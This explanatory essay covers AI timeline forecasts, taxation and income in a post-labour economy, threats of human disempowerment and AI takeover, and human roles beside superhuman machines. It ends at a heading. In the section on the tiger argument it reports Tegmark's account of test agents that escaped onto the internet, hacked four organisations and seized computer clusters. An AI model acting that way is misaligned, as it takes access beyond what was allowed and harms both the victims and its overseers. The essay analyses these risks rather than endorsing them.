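The answer depends on what experts will say as well as on what machines can do. If machines met the definition in 2035 but half the panel would not admit it until 2040, the correct answer would be 2040. The institute had already had to revise its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, because of an error over a similarly framed question.

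### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast something is growing and how far it has to grow. If it doubles at a constant rate,

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon. If the horizon doubled every 170 days, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month in about four years, or 2029.

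METR has since measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. At the old rate, models would reach a one-month horizon in November 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, they would reach it in February 2028, and if it doubles every three months, in the summer of 2027.

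Choosing the target time horizon is harder. An AI that can do a month-long programming task can't necessarily outdo everyone at everything, and nobody knows what horizon would show that it could. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to predict something much narrower, the date when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They found it unclear which horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend should speed up as models improve.

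They therefore prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers, by estimating how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today, the next doublings make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it relies on programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them, which have been badly wrong before.

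Progress outside programming may be slower. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a wide range of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, frontier models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. That projection is for work of the lowest quality an employer would accept, which is far below what the best people produce, and it excludes tasks that aren't text-based.

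### Modelling the research loop

In a model of the research loop, progress can speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The model assumes that an equation fitted to human research will still hold when machines do most of it. A small error in the equation's exponent, r, can move the predicted date by years. If the first doubling of ability takes six months, ten doublings take just under three years when r is 1.2 but ten years when r is 0.8. The evidence so far isn't enough to distinguish between those two values.

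The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the best-known model of this kind. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

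The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

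They kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures is February 2027, but it moves later if the simulations must also match a much smaller speed-up in May. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that something in it is wrong, and they looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion.

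They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste (roughly, skill at choosing what to try next) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending people's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is only limited support for them, because the methods mostly use evidence about one company.

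OpenAI, however, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress in research published on 18 November, which used a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If Anthropic was partly catching up, OpenAI's result may be a better guide to progress at the frontier, and the forecasts for 2027 would lose much of their support. Mother Jones adds that most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

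Forecasters surveyed before METR's report also thought a great acceleration unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. In September, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, warned in a white paper that a year's advances might one day take weeks. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they too thought such an explosion far from certain.

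### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have recently underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, so most of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had already happened. The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2026, though METR has not published a measurement confirming this.

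Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which they expected a higher score than any model achieved. Epoch thinks this may have been chance, and notes that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It also found that people who expected machines to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the actual scores are a modest early test of whose dates are more accurate.

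In *AI 2027*, the most closely watched forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI automates programming in 2027 and reaches superintelligence the same year. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published, but that their median dates were later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail. For example, 2027 could have a 20% chance, more than any other year, while more than half the probability lay after 2028.

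AI 2027's early predictions were too fast. When the group graded its own scenario, it found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and company revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Uplift, the help that AI gives to AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. Second Thoughts gives these figures in an exchange and argues that the 65% comes mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are poor guides to how useful AI is. A co-author of the scenario replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

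The forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo admitted that progress was "somewhat slower" than in AI 2027, and the group's new date for superintelligence was 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April his median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. These forecasts follow new evidence closely, so further evidence could easily reverse the latest change.

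At almost the same time, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that AI 2027's projected task lengths were more than 100 times too long for real research work. Naam notes that AI 2027 had warned that test tasks and real work could differ a lot. Both verdicts can be true, since AI can speed up research without doing long projects alone, but it would have to do them alone to replace researchers.

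### Forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, gave perhaps the most alarming recent forecast. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In 2023 he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, though the question may have been slightly different. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he says his most obvious mistake has been expecting slower progress, and that he sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

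Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that any figure for the risk of an AI takeover is somebody's opinion, because there is no quantitative model to calculate it from and no set of similar past events to compare it with. The same is largely true of his one-in-three estimate.

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers, has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass a conversation test, answer some exam questions and play an old video game. In July 2026, the combined forecast for this was August 2028. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car, and the forecast for it was October 2032.

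Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
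| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and assembly | October 2032 | None |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
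| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three by November 2027 | No slowdown |

The best-known sceptics reject other people's dates more readily than they offer their own. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called AI 2027 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. LeCun's objection to language models implies delay only if companies keep relying on them. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, was more specific, telling Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away. His date is earlier than the AI Impacts survey's, and may sound sceptical only because others suggest AGI could arrive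 next year.

### Disagreements about words and about the world

Some of these forecasts conflict only because they use terms differently. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, as saying that the term "AGI" made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but means less now that systems are already quite general. Alexander separates AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that does half of them. He gives only a 50% chance that the second will follow the first in under ten years, so he could expect the first in 2034 and still agree with an economist who expects most office workers to have jobs in 2040.

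But researchers disagree even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it existed or would come within five years. The last two shares add up to 118%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must expect that breakthrough within five years. The sample is small, but it shows that someone can share LeCun's doubts about present methods and still expect an early date.

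Definitions explain even less of the difference between the two largest expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to fail at a tenth of tasks and cost five times as much as people. It is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition, yet the institute's date is eight years later. Requiring most of the panel to agree could account for some of that delay, but different experts and different wording probably account for more.

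The people who follow the subject most closely don't differ much on when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures group thinks it likely. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano expects much faster progress than the institute's experts do. He gives a one-in-three chance that machines will reach a more demanding milestone by November 2027, while the experts give about a 20% chance that machines will reach theirs by 2039. Some of the experts may have moved their dates forward since May, which would narrow the gap. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the speed-up at Anthropic will continue and spread to its rivals, and whether machines that excel at work a computer can check will soon be as good at everything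 else.

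## Income and political power when human labour is not needed

If wages shrink to almost nothing, people will have to live on what they own, on what the government pays them, or on charity. Pensioners already live on savings and state pensions, and some heirs have never had a job. For everybody to live this way, the economy would have to produce enough, and its owners would have to give up a share of it.

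### A small levy on a large economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then take over most of the work, output rises to 1,000 and workers' share falls from 60% to 2%. Workers now earn 20, and the other 980 goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. A 5% levy on that 980 raises 49. If the government pays all of it to workers, they have 69, which is 15% more than before, and the owners keep 931, up from 40.

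In practice workers would gain less, because governments already pay for schools and hospitals partly by taxing wages. If the tax on wages is 30%, workers keep 42 of the original 60 in wages and the government gets 18. When wages fall to 20, workers keep 14 and the government gets only 6, so it needs 12 from the levy to maintain funding for schools and hospitals. That leaves 37 to hand out, which brings workers' income to 51, still more than the original 42.

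The levy can be this small only because output has grown tenfold. If output merely doubled while the labour share fell to 2%, workers would earn 4, and replacing the 56 they had lost would take a levy of 29% on the remaining 196. Even an income of 69 might buy little if the machines' demand for land and energy made food and housing expensive.

If automation makes an economy much richer, there is enough for everyone, and the obstacle to sharing it is political. In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark said that the biggest profits from robots would come from paying the machines' owners the money that used to go to workers. A levy would return a little of that money, but by then the people who had to pay it would own nearly everything.

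### Taxing spending, capital or compute

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what governments should tax as labour loses its value. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the paper.

At first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. A tax on wages then raises little revenue, however high the rate, so Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax what people buy. Owners who live on dividends would pay this tax as well as workers. It does little to discourage investment, because an owner who earns 100 from her shares, spends 30 and reinvests 70 pays tax only on the 30.

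They would mostly avoid taxing capital at this stage, except for economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to attract investment. If an investor needs a 5% return to build a data centre and expects exactly 5%, a tax may stop her from building it. If she expects 25% because she owns the only suitable site, a tax can take most of the extra 20 points and she will still build. In practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded, and the profits of a successful AI company could be either.

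This reasoning counts against taxing compute or robots early on, because such taxes make the machines that produce the extra output more expensive to build. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, has the same problem if businesses pay it. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore charge it only to final customers, as with value added tax. Someone who wants slower automation might see the lost investment as a benefit. Korinek and Lockwood accept that, until labour has lost most of its value, a robot tax can also steer companies towards machines that help workers instead of replacing them.

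Later, AI systems might own resources and use them for purposes that involve no human consumer, such as building more AI systems. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly. They treat setting the rate as a harvesting problem, in which a society that takes more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4% a year. Under other assumptions it is about 11%. These rates apply to the capital itself, so they are much heavier than a 5% levy on income. If the capital earned 20% a year, the 4% tax would take about a fifth of the earnings. The model assumes that a government could collect this tax from machines that own most of the economy.

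One country acting alone would also find capital hard to tax, because a company can move its data centres or book its profits elsewhere. Spending is easier to tax, since the tax depends on where the buyer lives. But a country without AI companies could lose most of its wages to machines whose owners live abroad. Its people would then have little to spend, and its government could not tax the 980. It would need other governments to share the tax they collected.

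### Shares and basic income

A government can own part of the economy instead of taxing it. If a public fund held 5% of all the capital in the example, it would receive the same 49 as the levy. Norway already invests its oil money through a fund of this kind. Under a related proposal, Universal Basic Capital, people would own shares in AI companies directly. AI companies could also sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptionally large profits.

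Korinek and Lockwood like these schemes because they work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages. If AI takes most of the jobs, the shares probably pay a great deal. Unlike a tax on capital, the schemes also don't discourage investment.

But somebody has to pay for the shares, and their price already reflects the profits investors expect. A government that waits until AI is visibly replacing workers will pay far more. Poor households might sell their shares as soon as they got them, which would concentrate ownership again. And a windfall clause depends on a company keeping a promise that has become extremely expensive.

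*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives another reason to act early. Workers save part of their wages, and those savings help pay for new machines. Automation may eventually reach a point the paper calls breakaway, where it no longer depends on workers' savings. Before then, workers can still buy a share of the machines out of their pay. Afterwards, most of them would have little pay to save.

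*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists basic income among the usual proposals from people who expect AI to cause extreme unemployment. A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, and the money has to come from a tax or a public fund. The standard objection is that it discourages work, which matters less if employers no longer want human labour. A more lasting problem is that a government can cut the payment in any budget. A government can also seize people's shares, but the owners can usually challenge that in court.

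Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to the welfare state of the late 19th century, the modern income tax of the early 20th and the later rise of value added tax. Governments introduced each in response to a major shift in the economy, though they sometimes responded late. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so a government that reacted ten years late would leave many people without a living for most of a decade.

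### The tiger argument

All these proposals assume that people still control their governments. Tegmark doubts that they would, because people control tigers by being smarter, and smarter machines might control people in the same way. On Democracy Now! he compared this to a zoo, where the smarter species keeps the others in cages.

People have power over tigers because they cooperate in large numbers, pass on what they learn, and have guns and fences. Intelligence alone is not enough, because a physicist who meets a tiger in the forest is still in serious danger. Among people, too, the cleverest rarely rule. But intelligence helped to produce the guns and the cooperation, and machines may be able to cooperate more easily than people do, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model. People are also giving AI agents access to company networks and bank accounts, so the agents don't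 have to take it by force.

A better objection is that tigers did not design people, whereas developers choose what to train a machine to do and can test it and switch it off. How much protection this gives depends on how well the training works and whether anyone notices in time if it fails.

An intelligent machine also need not want power. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it has no desires. People and tigers compete for land because evolution gave them both needs, which a machine may lack. Tegmark replies that many AI systems do have goals, and that taking resources can help a machine achieve almost any goal. He cites the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in July 2026. By his account, they spent four and a half days on a task before working out that the best way to complete it was to get onto the open internet. They then hacked into four other organisations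 and took over several computer clusters at one of them, the AI company Hugging Face. His account does not suggest that they wanted to rule anybody. The incident is good evidence that an agent may seize computers without permission, but much weaker evidence that it could keep them against determined opposition.

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems could gain vast power without people losing theirs. Machines could run the electricity grid and design medicines while people kept electing governments. Whether the machines would accept this depends on whether their goals conflict with people's, and a comparison with tigers cannot settle that. Hanson notes in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that teams have usually had only modest leads over one another. If that continues, a machine that tried to take over would face rival machines of similar ability.

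The tiger argument shows that people might lose control, which is all Tegmark claimed in 2015. In 2026 he went further and called it "pretty obvious" that whoever first builds superintelligence in a race will lose, along with the rest of the world. The tiger argument does not support this stronger claim. Tegmark has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*.

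### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power to machines that never try to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that companies and governments treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers, who receive about 60% of American national income, and customers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff the offices and mostly obey the law without being forced, and even a dictator needs police who will follow his orders. Many states built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

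Governments rely on their citizens for tax revenue, labour and soldiers, but machines could supply most of this. If a government gets its revenue from AI companies, it loses less when its citizens are badly educated or ill. A strike achieves nothing if the strikers' work is no longer needed. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with autonomous weapons that work as intended would remove that check. People would still have the vote, but a government would have much less to lose by ignoring them.

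Competition pushes companies and countries to replace people with AI. A company that has people check each decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. If some countries limit their use of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up being those where citizens have the least influence.

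Economic, political and cultural losses can also make one another worse. The levy, for example, replaces the income that workers have lost, but it could also weaken their political power. A government that used to depend on its citizens for money now gives money to them, so they depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who have lost their economic power need the state's protection just as the state is losing its reasons to protect them.

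Culture might change in a similar way. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since people would presumably still choose much of what they read and watch.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or a basic income but have hardly any influence, and most of the economy serves purposes that no person chose. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They suggest taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies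 will try harder to get around a rule when the use of AI it forbids is more valuable.

### The comparison with oil states

Every government so far has needed its people's work, but some have needed it less than others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with states that live mainly on oil or minerals. Such a state gains little revenue from educating its citizens, so it may not invest in their education, and many resource-rich countries are poorer and less democratic than their neighbours. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it keeps improving and could also do the work of guards, whereas oil eventually runs out and needs people to pump and guard it.

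They also suggest that the curse would be taking hold if other countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Oil states differ greatly, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a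 paper in favour of token taxes, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats such as Oman's rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat. They are more hopeful about Norway, which was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. One study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that the resource curse is mainly a danger where institutions are weak, though no democracy has yet had an economy that needs hardly any workers.

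State pensions are further evidence against a strict version of the curse. Retired people pay relatively little tax and rarely go on strike, but rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. However, pensioners also have support from their working children, who want them looked after and expect pensions themselves. That support would be missing if nobody worked.

AI profits may also be less concentrated than oil profits. A company can build a better AI model than its rival's and sell it for less, but it can't create a better oil field. If competition keeps prices low, much of the gain goes to users, and a government would have to collect its taxes from many people and companies. The comparison with oil is most convincing if a few companies come to own most of the AI and robots.

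### Power in a few hands

Interviewing David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin raised the obvious objection that if people own all the AI systems, people get all the profits. Tom Davidson makes the same point in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Machines that work for their owners earn nothing for themselves. If the law let them keep wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People could also use AI to invest their money, so machines' greater skill at finance need not leave them behind.

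This answers the claim that everybody would lose power, but it does little for people who own nothing. Davidson expects the same pressures to concentrate power among a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He guesses that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals its makers did not intend is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does what its makers want. He calls these rough notes, written after a couple of days' thought. His main reason is that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would notice that they were losing power, could ask their AI systems for honest advice, and are few enough to make a deal.

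A small group could also take power quickly. A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If machines did the work of those troops, whoever controlled the machines would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson worries more about such a coup than about a gradual loss of power, because a coup would concentrate power more and might leave no time to respond.

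A gradual change would give people years to notice and react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. People who are losing their livelihoods have good reason to interrupt it, and at first they would still have votes, unions and savings. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that these means of resistance would themselves be weakening. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages also rise before they collapse, so people could be most content when they still had the most power to change course.

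People can also keep formal control without real power. British taxpayers send their money to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide how much they pay or what happens to it. The owners of an automated company could end up in a similar position if they approved decisions they did not understand. The comparison is limited, because English kings lost control of taxation only after a civil war and a revolution, while the owners might lose control without noticing.

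Owning shares protects people, but less than having work that others need, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but when human labour is not needed, someone who lives entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on if the government seized her shares.

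## What people would do if nobody needed their work

Suppose everyone has a secure income and machines do all the necessary work. People might still work alongside the machines and improve the results, provide services that others want from a person, decide what the machines should aim for, or play games and make things for their own sake. Much of the evidence on which of these activities would last comes from chess and Go, because machines overtook people at both games years ago.

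### Human-machine teams

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program during the game. The program was meant to do the calculating and leave the person free to think about strategy. Freestyle tournaments followed, open to any combination of people and programs, and these teams became known as centaurs. In 2005 an unknown entrant called ZackS won one of these tournaments against grandmasters who had their own computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs who were good at judging which of their programs to trust.

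*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the human-computer chess teams of 2005 to 2008, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. Kenneth Regan found more mixed results in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a newer program to judge about equal numbers of performances by teams and by programs alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer program's moves, but slightly under half of the top performances when he ranked them by average error.

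As the programs improved, it mattered less who was using them. In the world championship of correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may use computers. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America, players drew 75% of the games in the 25th final (ended 2013) and 93% in the 30th (ended 2019). The share fell to 87.5% in the 32nd, but only because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner. Ten players shared the title in the final that ended in 2025.

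Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so these draws don't prove that the players add nothing. ChessBase's 2018 article *Talking modern correspondence chess* still called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. That may have been true, but it is hard to check when almost nobody wins.

Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, a person with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than a person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons, almost all from newer studies. There, a person with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than a person alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the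 two. With a gap that size, if scores follow a bell curve, the better one working alone would beat the average team about 64% of the time.

The loss is less certain than the gain because only 54 of the newer experiments also tested the AI alone, and their results varied widely. Luck also affects whether people or the AI score higher alone, so comparing the team with the higher score slightly overstates the loss. AI agents did the searching and reading for the update, and people made only small checks.

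Adding a human reviewer can make an AI's results worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes but also overturns one in 20 of its correct answers. If the AI gets 80 answers out of 100 right, she raises the score to 86. If it gets 98 right, she corrects one mistake but overturns about five correct answers, lowering the score to about 94. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overturn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate answers.

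Better teamwork between people and AI could help. Teams did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that people also need feedback on their results and explanations from the AI. But dividing up a task improves the result only if the person does some part of it better than the AI.

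*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) argues that people's useful role can change instead of disappearing. In centaur chess, where people play with the help of programs, that role moved from finding good moves to choosing and tuning the programs. Machines may be able to take over that role too. Shoresh built teams from a strong chess program and another program that imitates human moves, and found that combining them could in principle help a lot. He then trained a network to choose between the two, and it chose better than a chess expert. So even if humanlike moves remain useful, a team may not need a human to supply them or to decide when to use them. Partnership with machines is likely to keep people useful for a while, but probably not once machines are better at everything.

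### Services that buyers want from a person

A violinist does not have to play better than a recording if her audience wants to hear a person. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were more attracted to a product if they believed it was handmade, partly because they felt it contained love. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted whatever worked best.

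*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they could not tell it from human work. These people wanted art made by humans, so human artists might keep their market even if machines improved. But buyers would have to trust the labels, and sellers would have a strong incentive to lie.

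These experiments are also weak evidence of how much extra people would pay in ordinary life. Most people sit on factory-made chairs and listen to far more recorded music than live music. A secure income would help, because someone who enjoyed making chairs could then sell them for very little.

Professional chess players already make a living from this kind of demand. Magnus Carlsen cannot beat the chess program on a phone, but he won $100,000 at a world championship in Germany in February 2026 (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*). But few people could earn a living this way, because one player can entertain millions. One-to-one services such as nursing, teaching and coaching could occupy far more people. If everybody wanted two hours a day of somebody else's undivided attention, each person would have to provide two hours a day on average. People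 may or may not want that much, since some might prefer a machine that never gets tired or bored.

### Choosing what the machines should do

A machine could design a better park than any landscape architect, but somebody still has to say whether the neighbourhood wants a pond or a football pitch. The right answer depends only on what the people who live there want. A machine might predict their wishes better than they could, but they may still care about making the choice themselves.

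Other choices are predictions, and machines could do better at those. The mathematician Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. If a good conjecture is one that leads to a lot of interesting mathematics, a machine could learn to spot it. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), AI models have already ranked the top 500 open problems in mathematics. But if a mathematician chooses a question because she wants to know the answer, nobody else can make that choice for her.

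Choosing goals also takes very little time. Residents could decide what to do about the pond in an evening. This role matters a great deal for whether people get the future they want, but most of them would still need other ways to spend their time.

### Games that machines have already won

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to compare each move with the alternatives. The quality of human play improved markedly after AI overtook people, and players tried new moves more often. Some of the improvement is presumably imitation, because professionals study with programs much like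 the one used to evaluate their moves.

Chess players have learned from machines as well. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that early chess computers helped players who had few human opponents, although those players did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a later experiment in which four leading grandmasters improved after studying ideas that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program.

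Not everybody finds the game as satisfying as before. Lee retired in 2019 and said that AI was one reason, since even the best human player could no longer be the best. Wilkenfeld, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that computers are taking the error and the adventure out of human chess. Players now memorise long sequences of opening moves that a program has recommended. One response has been to change the game. The championship that Carlsen won in February shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, which makes most of that preparation useless. (It is also called freestyle chess, but it bans computer help.)

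### Mathematicians after the October proofs

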